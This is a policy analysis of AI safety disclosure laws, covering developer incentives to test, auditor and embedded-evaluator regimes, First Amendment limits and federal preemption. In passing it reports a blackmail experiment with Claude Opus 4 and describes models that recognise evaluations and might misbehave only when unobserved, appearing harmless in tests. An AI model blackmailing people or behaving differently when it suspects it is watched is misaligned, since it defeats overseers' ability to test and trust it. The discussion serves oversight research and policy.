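Developers who must publish their results still have a reason to test if they can repair flaws before reporting. SB 53 probably allows this for many flaws, because its transparency report covers the model that the developer deploys. This is a good outcome if the repair makes the model safer, but a bad one if it only improves the score.

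### What a duty to test would change

Polinsky and Shavell note that mandatory disclosure would have no such drawback if the government could regulate testing perfectly. In the first example, a developer with a duty to test could no longer legally avoid the $2.6 million loss. It would still have an incentive to break the law unless the penalty, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, exceeded $2.6 million. If only one violation in ten were detected, the penalty would have to exceed $26 million.

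A duty to test also leaves open how hard the developer has to look. Suppose that it runs a cheap-looking but equally expensive test that misses half of all problems, and that customers can't tell the difference. The chance of a bad result falls from 30% to 15%, and the test is worth

$$0.85\times 2-0.15\times 10-1=-0.8$$

A test that no model could fail would be worth +1, so a reluctant developer would choose the weakest test it could defend. The law would therefore need to include rules on elicitation.

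Regulators of ordinary products deal with this by specifying the test. Polinsky and Shavell give two American examples. Bicycle makers must test their brakes for a rider of 150 pounds, but not for a heavier rider or for how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must expose a mattress to a flame of a set intensity for 30 minutes, but they don't have to test it for longer or check whether the smoke is toxic. An inspector can enforce rules this exact, but a manufacturer can comply with them without learning whether the brakes would stop a heavier rider. A law that named one virology test would have the same weakness.

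### Testing under the developer's own framework

SB 53 imposes a duty to publish but very little duty to run particular tests, because developers assess risk under their own frameworks. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly committee that heard the bill in July 2025, said developers "will be defining their own safety protocols", according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). In Polinsky and Shavell's terms, a developer still controls how much it finds out.

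Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that the act does not stop a large company from writing, in effect, that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. No major developer is likely to publish that, but one might more plausibly leave an awkward test out of its next framework. Skipping a test that the framework promises can cost up to $1 million per violation, less than the $2.6 million the developer saves in the example. Dropping the promise costs even less, since the developer only has to publish and justify the change.

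The duty is looser for models that stay inside the company. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* requires developers to send the state confidential summaries of "any assessment" of internal use. Unless its framework commits it to making an assessment, a developer can make none and have nothing to summarise.

There is no good evidence yet that SB 53 has reduced testing. Zhu found that three quarters of material changes to safety frameworks weakened or removed a commitment, as the theory would predict, but some of those changes came before the act. Developers also publish many results that a purely calculating company would have avoided, such as the blackmail experiment with Claude Opus 4. They have employees who care about the results, and they need testing to make products that work. The act is most likely to reduce testing where tests are expensive and failures are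 embarrassing and hard to fix, so it is more likely to discourage a bioweapons trial with human participants than a test for prompt injection.

### Surgeons who avoided the sickest patients

The best-studied case of gaming under mandatory disclosure is heart surgery. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing report cards on patient outcomes after coronary bypass surgery. Supporters expected that hospitals would improve and that patients would find the best surgeons, according to NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients*. Sceptics expected doctors to turn away severely ill patients to protect their rankings.

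Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, used national data on patients in Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. They found that the report cards improved the matching of patients with hospitals but also led providers to select their patients. Hospitals performed fewer bypasses on severely ill people and gave them less effective treatments that the report cards didn't cover, according to a University of Bristol summary. Overall, care used more resources and health outcomes got worse, particularly for sicker patients. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had left patients and society worse off, at least in the short run.

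Healthcare Economist's blog post *do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012), which reviews this and later research, concludes that report cards affect quality and patient selection only when the public can see them. If AI developers respond the same way, confidential reporting to the EU's AI Office should produce less gaming and less improvement than public disclosure would. The comparison is loose, though, because the AI Office can order changes to a model.

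An AI developer can select its tests much as a surgeon selects patients. It can leave the hardest attacks out of a safeguard test, which raises the score without making the model safer. It can also move risk to places the reports don't cover, such as small updates it considers too minor for a new report. This selection would be harder to detect than the surgeons' was. Researchers could find the missing bypass operations in Medicare's records, but nobody outside a developer has a record of the attacks it decided not to try.

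### Accurate scores that mislead

Another way to raise a score is to train the model on the test questions. Suppose a refusal test consists of 100 harmful requests that anyone can download. A model trained on them might refuse 98 of the 100, but only 80 of 100 new requests of the same kind. The published score of 98% would be accurate but would badly overstate the protection. This can also happen by accident, because test questions spread online and end up in training data. A tester with private questions can usually find the gap.

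A developer that wants to look safe benefits from a low score on tests of dangerous capabilities, and it can get one by putting less effort into elicitation. This doesn't require cheating, since a team under pressure to launch may stop testing once the model has failed a few times.

A vague summary can leave out most of what a test found. In Anthropic's bioweapons trial, an uplift of 5 or more would have meant significant risk, and the result was 2.53. A developer could have written that the uplift "remained below the level associated with significant risk", but that would be equally true of 4.9 or of 1.0, which means the model gave no help. The sentence would also have omitted that Anthropic could not rule out the need for stricter protections.

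Results may mislead even when the developer has done everything properly, because the model may recognise the test. In an alignment test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an evaluation, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Suspicion doesn't show that a model behaves differently. In an extreme case, though, a model might never misbehave when it suspects a test and misbehave 10% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspected a test in 96% of runs, testers would measure a misbehaviour rate of 0.4%, 25 times lower than the rate when it has no suspicions.

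Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model that can deceive and can recognise tests could appear harmless in an evaluation and act differently after release. It argues that outside testers need "white-box" access, meaning access to a model's internal workings, so that they can look for suspicion of being tested that doesn't appear in the model's written reasoning. Apollo has a commercial interest in getting more access, but its argument is sound, because a tester who sees only a model's answers can't easily tell whether it would behave the same way outside the test.

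### What each check can verify

California's 2025 expert report said that "transparency alone is insufficient", in a passage that Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes. The report gave the example of tobacco companies, which distorted public understanding despite the available evidence, and called for independent verification. The table compares five ways of checking what developers report. Four exist in law or in practice, and the last is in a California bill.

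| Check | What it can verify | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for false statements (SB 53) | Whether a claim about catastrophic risk is materially false or misleading | Tests that the developer never ran; claims made reasonably and in good faith |
| Random samples for the AI Office (EU Code) | Whether a test's questions and answers match the developer's description | Rare failures; evaluations missing from the report |
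| Evaluators that the developer pays | The results of the tests they run themselves | Versions and records that the developer doesn't show them |
| Annual audits (Illinois) | Whether the developer follows its framework and the law | Whether the framework demands enough; problems that arise between audits |
| State-assigned embedded evaluators (ASSURE Act) | How the developer tests a model before using or releasing it | Behaviour that testing doesn't bring out |

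Liability for false statements deters developers from lying but does little to make them test their models. A developer that has never tested a model for chemical risks can truthfully say that it has no evidence of any. If it ran the test and found a risk, it could no longer say this, so liability may give developers slightly more reason not to test.

Polinsky and Shavell compare two forms of liability for the harm itself. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it took too little care, so the customers of careful firms bear their own losses, and the choice between mandatory and voluntary disclosure stays as difficult as before. Under strict liability, the firm pays for all the harm its product does, however careful it was. Customers then don't need to know the risk, because the firm will compensate them, but the firm wants to know it to set its price. The two disclosure rules become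 equivalent, and the firm has a reason to test under either.

Strict liability could work well for leaked customer data, but it works badly for the catastrophes that SB 53 covers, because a company can't pay out more than it is worth and can't compensate the dead. A developer that expected any catastrophe to bankrupt it would have little financial reason to find out whether its model might kill a thousand people or a million.

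### Evaluators that the developer pays

Outside evaluators make a result more credible because they have a reputation to lose. Polinsky and Shavell assume in their model that firms can prove their results to customers, for example by having "a reputable independent entity" attest to them.

Paid evaluators sometimes report unfavorable findings, as Apollo Research did about an early version of Claude Opus 4. But their findings apply only to the version the developer gives them, and Anthropic had no Apollo test results for the final model.

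The developer decides which evaluator to hire, when the work starts and usually how much the evaluator may publish. An evaluator that depends on repeat business knows that its client could choose a less demanding firm next time. Even if every evaluator is honest, the developer can pick one whose methods suit it, because competent evaluators can differ a good deal in how much effort they put into elicitation.

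Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers say they get far less time with models before release than they used to, and that the cost of the computing power they need has soared. A rushed test is likely to find less, and a customer who reads that an outside firm tested the model will seldom learn how long the firm had.

An evaluator also can't show that the developer has no worse result elsewhere. Polinsky and Shavell assume that private auditors can't discover whether a firm is withholding what it knows, whereas the state has a better chance because it can issue subpoenas and compel testimony under oath. The California attorney general has complained that OpenAI gave thin answers to his subpoenas, and if he is right, even those powers have limits.

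### Annual audits in Illinois

The annual audits in Illinois, expected to start in 2028, come with rules on access and on keeping and publishing the results, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Auditors will have access to internal material, so they should be able to catch a developer that promised a test and didn't run it, which readers of a system card could only suspect.

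The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, compares AI auditors to the accounting firms that audit large companies. It points out that one fraud can destroy an auditor, as happened to Arthur Andersen after it approved the accounts of the energy company Enron. But Andersen's strong incentive to protect its reputation did not stop it from approving the accounts, and the firm suffered the consequences only after investors had lost their money. A similar delay would be far worse if an AI auditor had missed a catastrophic risk.

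Financial auditors have detailed accounting rules to check the books against. According to the Transparency Coalition, the only generally recognised framework for managing AI risk is a voluntary one that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023. An auditor in Illinois will therefore mostly have to check a developer's conduct against the developer's own framework. A company with a vague framework could pass easily, while a company that promised 30 demanding tests and ran 29 would have a violation on its record. Audits could thus add to the incentive to promise less.

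An annual audit is also slow. Developers release models several times a year, so customers would often be choosing one that no auditor had reviewed. They could learn something useful from the audit about the company's habits, but not whether a particular score is right.

Other states have begun to regulate auditors. In 2026 California passed SB 813, which has a state agency convene working groups to set standards for AI auditors, and AB 1405, which creates a register and bars anyone not on it from conducting AI audits. An early version of AB 1405 also set minimum standards for audits under any state law, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system. These measures should help customers distinguish a serious auditor from a firm that sells certificates, but California's SB 53 still doesn't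 require frontier developers to hire an auditor.

### Embedded evaluators in the ASSURE Act

On 7 December 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act, to strengthen SB 53. Her office's page on the bill, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), says it is unclear whether any incident of the past year, including the attack on Hugging Face, met SB 53's threshold for reporting to the government. Much of what the public knows about those incidents comes from companies that chose to disclose them.

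Two parts of the bill affect developers' incentive to test. Developers would have to assess their frontier models for catastrophic risk before using them internally and again before release, so they could no longer avoid a bad result by not testing. The state would also assign independent evaluators to work inside large developers, so these companies couldn't replace a strict evaluator with a more lenient one.

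An evaluator inside the company could see much that outsiders can't, if the final law gives it enough access. It could ask why a team stopped after five attempts, compare a draft summary with the underlying scores, and notice that a model had failed a test three times before it passed. In the earlier example, an inside evaluator would be more likely to detect the skipped test and would make the half-hearted test harder to defend. It would also help with accidents involving unreleased models, which a launch-day report doesn't cover.

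The bill would also cover more companies. It would define a large developer as one that spends over $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, whereas SB 53 uses revenue. A well-funded laboratory with almost no sales could therefore fall under the strictest rules. The threshold for a frontier model would drop to 10^25 computing operations, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *RTFB*, a close reading of the bill. The EU already uses that figure.

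The bill would give developers 24 hours to report a critical safety incident, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk. It would also go beyond checking reports by allowing the Office of Emergency Services to issue emergency orders to contain an incident or to disclose information about it. Americans for Responsible Innovation had objected that, under SB 53, a company could find a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already on sale and have no duty to reduce it.

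Embedded evaluators also have weaknesses. People who work alongside a company's staff for months may come to share its view of which risks matter. They will also see trade secrets and dangerous technical details, so much of what they find will have to stay confidential. Readers of a launch announcement would benefit only if the evaluators could state publicly whether the developer's summary was accurate. Even one sentence saying so, from an evaluator the company didn't choose, would be more useful than another page of the company's assurances. Some models can recognise when they are being tested, which remains a problem even for evaluators who see every test, unless they can also examine the model's internal workings.

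The bill has strong backing. Mowshowitz reports that California's Department of Justice is a co-sponsor, the Speaker of the Assembly is a co-author, and several employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have praised it. He also endorses it, expecting legislators to fix its technical problems. But Bauer-Kahan's committee also voted 9–0 for SB 53 when it required third-party audits, and that requirement had been removed two months later.

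If the ASSURE Act passes, the state will need evaluators who understand virology, hacking and the behaviour of AI agents well enough to challenge a developer's own specialists. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues already say in their guide to implementing SB 53 that California must strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. The obvious recruits are the independent testers who spoke to Axios, but they said they can't keep up.

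## Limits on what a law can make developers say

A law could require developers to put a standard table of safety results at the top of the launch announcement and have outside evaluators check it. In the United States, such rules would have to comply with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people and companies speak. A mandated format also has to leave out details that would help an attacker, be consistent with whatever Congress decides, and be affordable for small developers.

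### How American courts review a disclosure rule

How strictly a court reviews a disclosure rule depends mainly on what the rule makes a company say.

| Level of review | Speech it covers | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* test | Purely factual and uncontroversial statements about a company's own product or service | The rule reasonably serves the state's interest and isn't unduly burdensome |
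| Intermediate scrutiny | Other commercial speech | The rule directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary |
| Strict scrutiny | Non-commercial speech, such as political opinions | The rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and nothing less restrictive would work |

Commercial speech is mainly speech that proposes a sale, but courts also include some facts buyers need about a transaction. States usually win under the *Zauderer* test and usually lose under strict scrutiny, so the parties spend much of their argument on which test applies.

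The *Zauderer* test comes from a 1985 Supreme Court case about an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost. The Court held that Ohio could require him to disclose that they might still owe court costs. A commentary from the American Enterprise Institute objects to applying the test in settings so different from that one, but several appeals courts have applied it to other products.

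In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled against two notices that California required of pregnancy counselling centres, most of which oppose abortion. Licensed clinics had to tell visitors that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court held that the *Zauderer* test didn't apply to this notice, because it described the state's services instead of the clinics' own and because abortion is controversial. Unlicensed centres had to state in their advertisements that they had no medical licence. Although this notice was about the centres themselves, the Court found it unduly burdensome, because even a two-word billboard could need a 29-word notice in up to 13 languages.

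*National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* concerned a rule for companies whose products might contain minerals that financed armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Some had to state that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". A federal appeals court rejected that requirement in 2014 and 2015, partly because it required companies to call their own products morally tainted. The court left most of the rule in place, including duties to investigate and report on the minerals' origin.

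*X Corp. v. Bonta* (Smith, 2024) is closer to AI. California had required large social media companies to report whether and how they defined hate speech, disinformation and four other kinds of content. The state called this a transparency measure. Judge Smith, writing for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that it required companies to disclose their opinions on politically fraught questions. The court therefore applied strict scrutiny and ordered an injunction against those provisions.

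### Test scores and risk assessments

A recent ruling on climate disclosures is the best guide to how courts might treat a mandated safety score. On 9 November 2026, the Ninth Circuit blocked California from requiring large companies to report their climate-related financial risks and indirect emissions, but let the state require them to report their own emissions, including those from the energy they buy (Stempel, 2026, *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*).

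WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court treated a company's disclosure of its own emissions as factual commercial speech, similar to a product warning for investors. The court applied intermediate scrutiny without deciding whether the easier *Zauderer* test would be enough. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) contrasts the emissions disclosures with the risk reports, which would have made companies predict future laws and lawsuits and judge how climate change should affect their strategy. The ruling is preliminary, so the court decided only which side was likely to win.

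A safety score resembles a company's report of its own emissions. A developer that reports its model blocked 89% of about 600 attacks is describing a test of its own product, not endorsing a policy. Judges who disagree about disclosure laws may still agree that a state can require such figures. In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (Koh and Bea, 2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law that makes drug companies report on price increases. Judge Bea dissented over the requirement to explain the factors behind an increase, but he agreed that Oregon could require companies to report prices and sales revenue.

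The summaries that SB 53 already requires may be harder to defend than a table of scores because they cover assessments of catastrophic risk, which involve predicting what strangers might do with a model. The Ninth Circuit has objected to the climate-risk reports and also to a California requirement to report how online services might harm children. In a 2024 opinion quoted by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the court wrote that the requirement concerning children "falls well short of satisfying strict First Amendment scrutiny".

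California could reply that SB 53 lets developers assess their own products by their own methods and in their own words. This difference from the climate law may not be enough, because the social media law also required companies to report only on policies they already had, and Judge Smith thought this didn't make their views commercial speech.

A table of scores could still be challenged if people disagreed about what the test showed. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit ruled against a California cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate because scientific bodies disagreed about whether it causes cancer. A developer therefore has a weaker objection to publishing that its model answered 44% of the questions in a virology test than to publishing that the model is dangerously helpful with bioweapons. The choice of test also matters, because a score for refusing to produce hate speech would require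 the state to define hate speech, which comes close to what the court rejected in *X Corp.* Scoring a model on resistance to prompt injection wouldn't raise that problem.

The state also needs evidence that disclosure works. In the climate case, the court credited studies that found emissions reductions of about 7% to 8% under mandatory reporting. It rejected the state's separate argument about misleading advertising because the record didn't support it. California has no equivalent study for AI safety results, and the evidence from restaurants and medicines is indirect. A trial that showed readers launch pages with and without a safety table would be useful in court and to legislators.

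### Results at the top of the announcement

A launch announcement is largely an advertisement, so it is natural to apply the *Zauderer* test to it. The difficulty is showing that a required disclosure is not too burdensome. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit blocked a San Francisco rule that health warnings must fill 20% of some advertisements for sugary drinks, because the city's own evidence suggested that 10% might be enough. A law that reserved half of a launch page for safety information would probably fail for the same reason. It would have a better chance if it required three safety scores and a link wherever a developer publishes its capability scores.

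An equal-prominence rule is therefore legally safer than a rule that safety must come first, because a state defending a safety-first rule would have to explain why showing safety results beside the coding scores was not enough. The equal-prominence rule should also apply only to pages that promote a model. If a chief executive's essay on the future of AI mentions a new model, requiring a safety table there would interfere with political speech, which has much stronger protection.

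Oregon's drug-price law suggests another route, requiring manufacturers to report to a state agency, which publishes most of the information. Judge Koh argued in *Stolfi* that this burdens a company less than making it put the same facts in its own advertisements. She suggested that such requirements shouldn't automatically face strict scrutiny, although the court didn't have to settle the point.

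California could likewise collect a standard table from each developer and publish the tables itself. This arrangement is the easiest to defend in court, but it may also be the least noticed, because few people reading a launch announcement would visit a state agency's website. Leaderboards and comparison sites could reach some of those readers by republishing the results, as Yelp did with San Francisco's restaurant scores.

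### A safety grade that the state defines

If California defined "low", "medium" and "high" risk and made every developer publish a grade for its own model, the rule would resemble the conflict-minerals label, since the state would choose the words and the company would have to apply them to itself. A single grade also requires someone to decide how much each risk matters. A model that often lies but is useless for weapons might deserve a better or worse grade than one that rarely lies but is useful for weapons. A developer that disagreed with the state's weighting would have to call its own product dangerous. Of the three possible duties (a score, a prominent score and a grade), the grade is the most likely to face strict scrutiny.

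The state could test the models and publish its own grades, because the First Amendment doesn't stop a government from speaking for itself. It could also make developers display a card that clearly came from state inspectors, as in Los Angeles restaurants. That would still compel developers to carry a message, but readers would be less likely to mistake it for the developer's own opinion. Or the state could require developers to report each result next to their own threshold, which would avoid the state's vocabulary.

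### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

xAI's pending challenge to California's AB 2013 could affect all of these options. The law requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data, covering 12 topics. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law compels speech, takes trade secrets without compensation and is too vague.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on 4 March 2026. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between models, and he applied intermediate scrutiny. In his view, it "strained credulity" to argue that no consumer could learn anything useful from them. But he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on the First Amendment, partly because the record didn't yet show whether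 the law required more disclosure than necessary.

*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and hadn't ruled by 28 November, so developers still had to publish the training data summaries. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. xAI argues that California has asserted only an interest in "consumer curiosity", and that this isn't sufficient, according to *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (MLex, 2026). A law about safety tests would start from a stronger position, because preventing deaths is a weightier purpose than satisfying curiosity.

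Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could also endanger SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws. A ruling based on trade secrets or vagueness would threaten them less. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer whose group filed a brief against xAI, told Transformer that he expects the courts to favour California but worries that repeated requests for injunctions could pause and restart disclosure laws unpredictably. In the climate ruling, nine days before the hearing, the same court accepted factual reports on a company's own operations, which makes a broad victory for xAI less likely.

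### Results that are dangerous or valuable to rivals

Even where a state may compel disclosure, it shouldn't require developers to publish everything about a test.

| Detail | Risk in publishing it | What readers lose without it |
|---|---|---|
| Class of method, such as a human trial or a multiple-choice test | Very low | Whether two developers tested in a similar way |
| Threshold and result | Usually low | How close the model came to the limit |
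| Model version, safeguards, attempts and margin of error | Low | Whether two scores are comparable |
| Prompts, tools and successful attacks | High until the developer fixes the weakness | Whether the testers tried hard enough |
| Questions and sample answers | High for weapons tests | Whether the test measures the right thing |

"Pass" or "fail" is the safest result to publish, but it reveals little without the threshold. Suppose one developer sets its limit for bioweapons uplift at 2.8 and measures 2.5, while another sets its limit at 5 and measures 4.5. Both models pass, although the second gives much more help. If both developers publish their thresholds and results, readers can see the difference and would-be attackers learn nothing about how to make a weapon.

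A pass can also hide how uncertain a result is. In Anthropic's bioweapons trial, the average scores were 25% without the model and 63% with it, each give or take 13 points. If those margins describe the possible error in the averages, the most extreme combinations give an uplift anywhere between

$$\frac{63-13}{25+13}\approx 1.3 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{63+13}{25-13}\approx 6.3$$

The lower figure is well below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8, and the higher one is above 5, the level that would mean significant risk.

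Ranking models by their usefulness for weapons would probably give attackers little extra help in choosing one, because general science and coding scores already show which models are most capable. The concern is greater for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can try to remove its safeguards. Attack methods are more sensitive, and a law could handle them as security researchers handle software flaws, which they usually report to the company first and publish in detail after it has had time to fix them.

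Developers also want to protect trade secrets. xAI argued that its training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Judge Bernal found the claim too general because xAI hadn't alleged that its datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive. A developer would have an even weaker claim over a test score, which doesn't show a rival how to build the model. It would have a stronger claim over software it wrote to draw out a model's abilities.

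If companies can decide what to withhold, they may withhold a lot. By May 2020, drug manufacturers had made 4,865 trade-secret claims in 1,112 reports to Oregon, more than four per report. According to Koh and Bea, the manufacturers said the total had passed 10,500 by December 2023. Oregon can publish a trade secret if the public interest requires it, but it had never done so.

SB 53's redaction clause could create similar gaps in a standard table. If one developer withholds the number of attempts and another withholds the state of the safeguards, readers can't compare their scores, even though each report omits only one detail. A law could prevent this by listing a few low-risk items, including these two, that developers may not redact.

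### Federal law and the states

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considers too burdensome. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify objectionable ones, including any that compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

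A president can't repeal a state law by executive order. The FCC can override one only with powers Congress has given it, which mainly cover communications such as telephone and broadcasting. States would surely dispute that those powers extend to tests for bioweapons risk. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (September 2026) still treated federal standards as a future possibility and noted that Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law.

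All three state laws provide for such standards. A state agency can recognise a federal rule that is at least roughly as strict as the state's, and a developer can then file a declaration that it will follow the federal rule instead. A developer that then breaks the federal rule also breaks state law. But Morrison Foerster explains that California's and New York's clauses cover only reports of critical safety incidents, while Illinois's also covers frameworks and audits. None covers the launch-day transparency report. A developer would therefore still have to publish the summaries that state law requires even if a federal agency adopted a better format, unless federal law overrode the state duty.

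Congress could override state disclosure laws. In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the bill would override some state laws, and that Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The wording on state law matters for launch reporting because, if Congress cancelled the states' disclosure duties without creating its own, developers could again decide whether to publish their results at all.

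The best argument for a single national format is that it would make results comparable. If New York required the success rate for one attack attempt and California required the rate for ten, a developer might have to publish both 5% and 40% for the same weakness. A national format would also give companies a single set of rules to follow. And the federal government is better placed than any state to judge tests that involve classified knowledge of weapons.

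Supporters of state laws answer that nobody yet knows which format works and that states can correct mistakes faster. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that many state legislatures pass hundreds of bills a year, while updating a federal law can take years even when lawmakers agree it is necessary. The group therefore wants any federal law to let an agency change which models and developers the law covers and start a formal process for setting standards. Without that power, a national format might stay in force long after its tests had become useless.

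State laws on AI disclosure are less useful as experiments than restaurant grading rules were. In Los Angeles County, researchers could compare cities with and without mandatory grade cards, because a card in one city's restaurants wasn't on display in another's. A system card that California requires is published online, where Texans can read it too, so researchers can't use Texans as a control group. They can still compare how developers respond to each new state requirement.

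A reasonable compromise is for Congress to set the columns of the table and let states require additional rows. Every developer would state the model version, safeguards, attempts and margin of error in the same way, but a state worried about sycophancy, for example, could require a result on it without waiting for Congress.

### The cost to smaller developers

Filling in a table costs little once a developer has the results, but getting them can be expensive. A bioweapons trial needs participants, expert graders and researchers who know how to draw out a model's abilities, and a small company needs roughly as many as a large one. If a full set of tests cost $2 million, that would be 0.4% of annual revenue for a company earning $500 million but 20% for one earning $10 million.

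California often deals with this by exempting companies below a size threshold, but it has set the line in very different places.

| California law | What companies must disclose | Annual revenue threshold |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | Over $500 million, plus a training-compute threshold |
| AB 587 | Social media terms and moderation practices | $100 million |
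| SB 253 | Greenhouse gas emissions | Over $1 billion |
| SB 261 | Climate-related financial risks | Over $500 million |
| AB 2013 | Summary of AI training data | None |

Popular AI notes that AB 2013 applies to free systems as well as paid ones, and to people who substantially modify someone else's model. Such broad coverage is easier to justify for training data than for safety tests, because a developer should already know roughly what data it used but may know nothing about its model's virology skills until it pays for a test.

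Revenue is a good measure of what a company can afford but a poor one of how dangerous its models are. A start-up with wealthy investors and no sales can train a powerful model, and an open-weight model from a small laboratory can reach millions of people. SB 53's compute threshold tracks the risk more closely, but a developer that trains more efficiently could build an equally capable model and stay under it.

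A law could reduce the burden on small developers without exempting them completely. Every developer above a modest compute threshold could fill in the same short table, with "not tested" as a permitted answer, and only large companies would have to run the expensive tests. Filling in the table would take a small developer perhaps a few hours. Customers would at least learn which risks nobody had checked the model for. Developers would have to replace those answers with results as they grew or their models became more capable.
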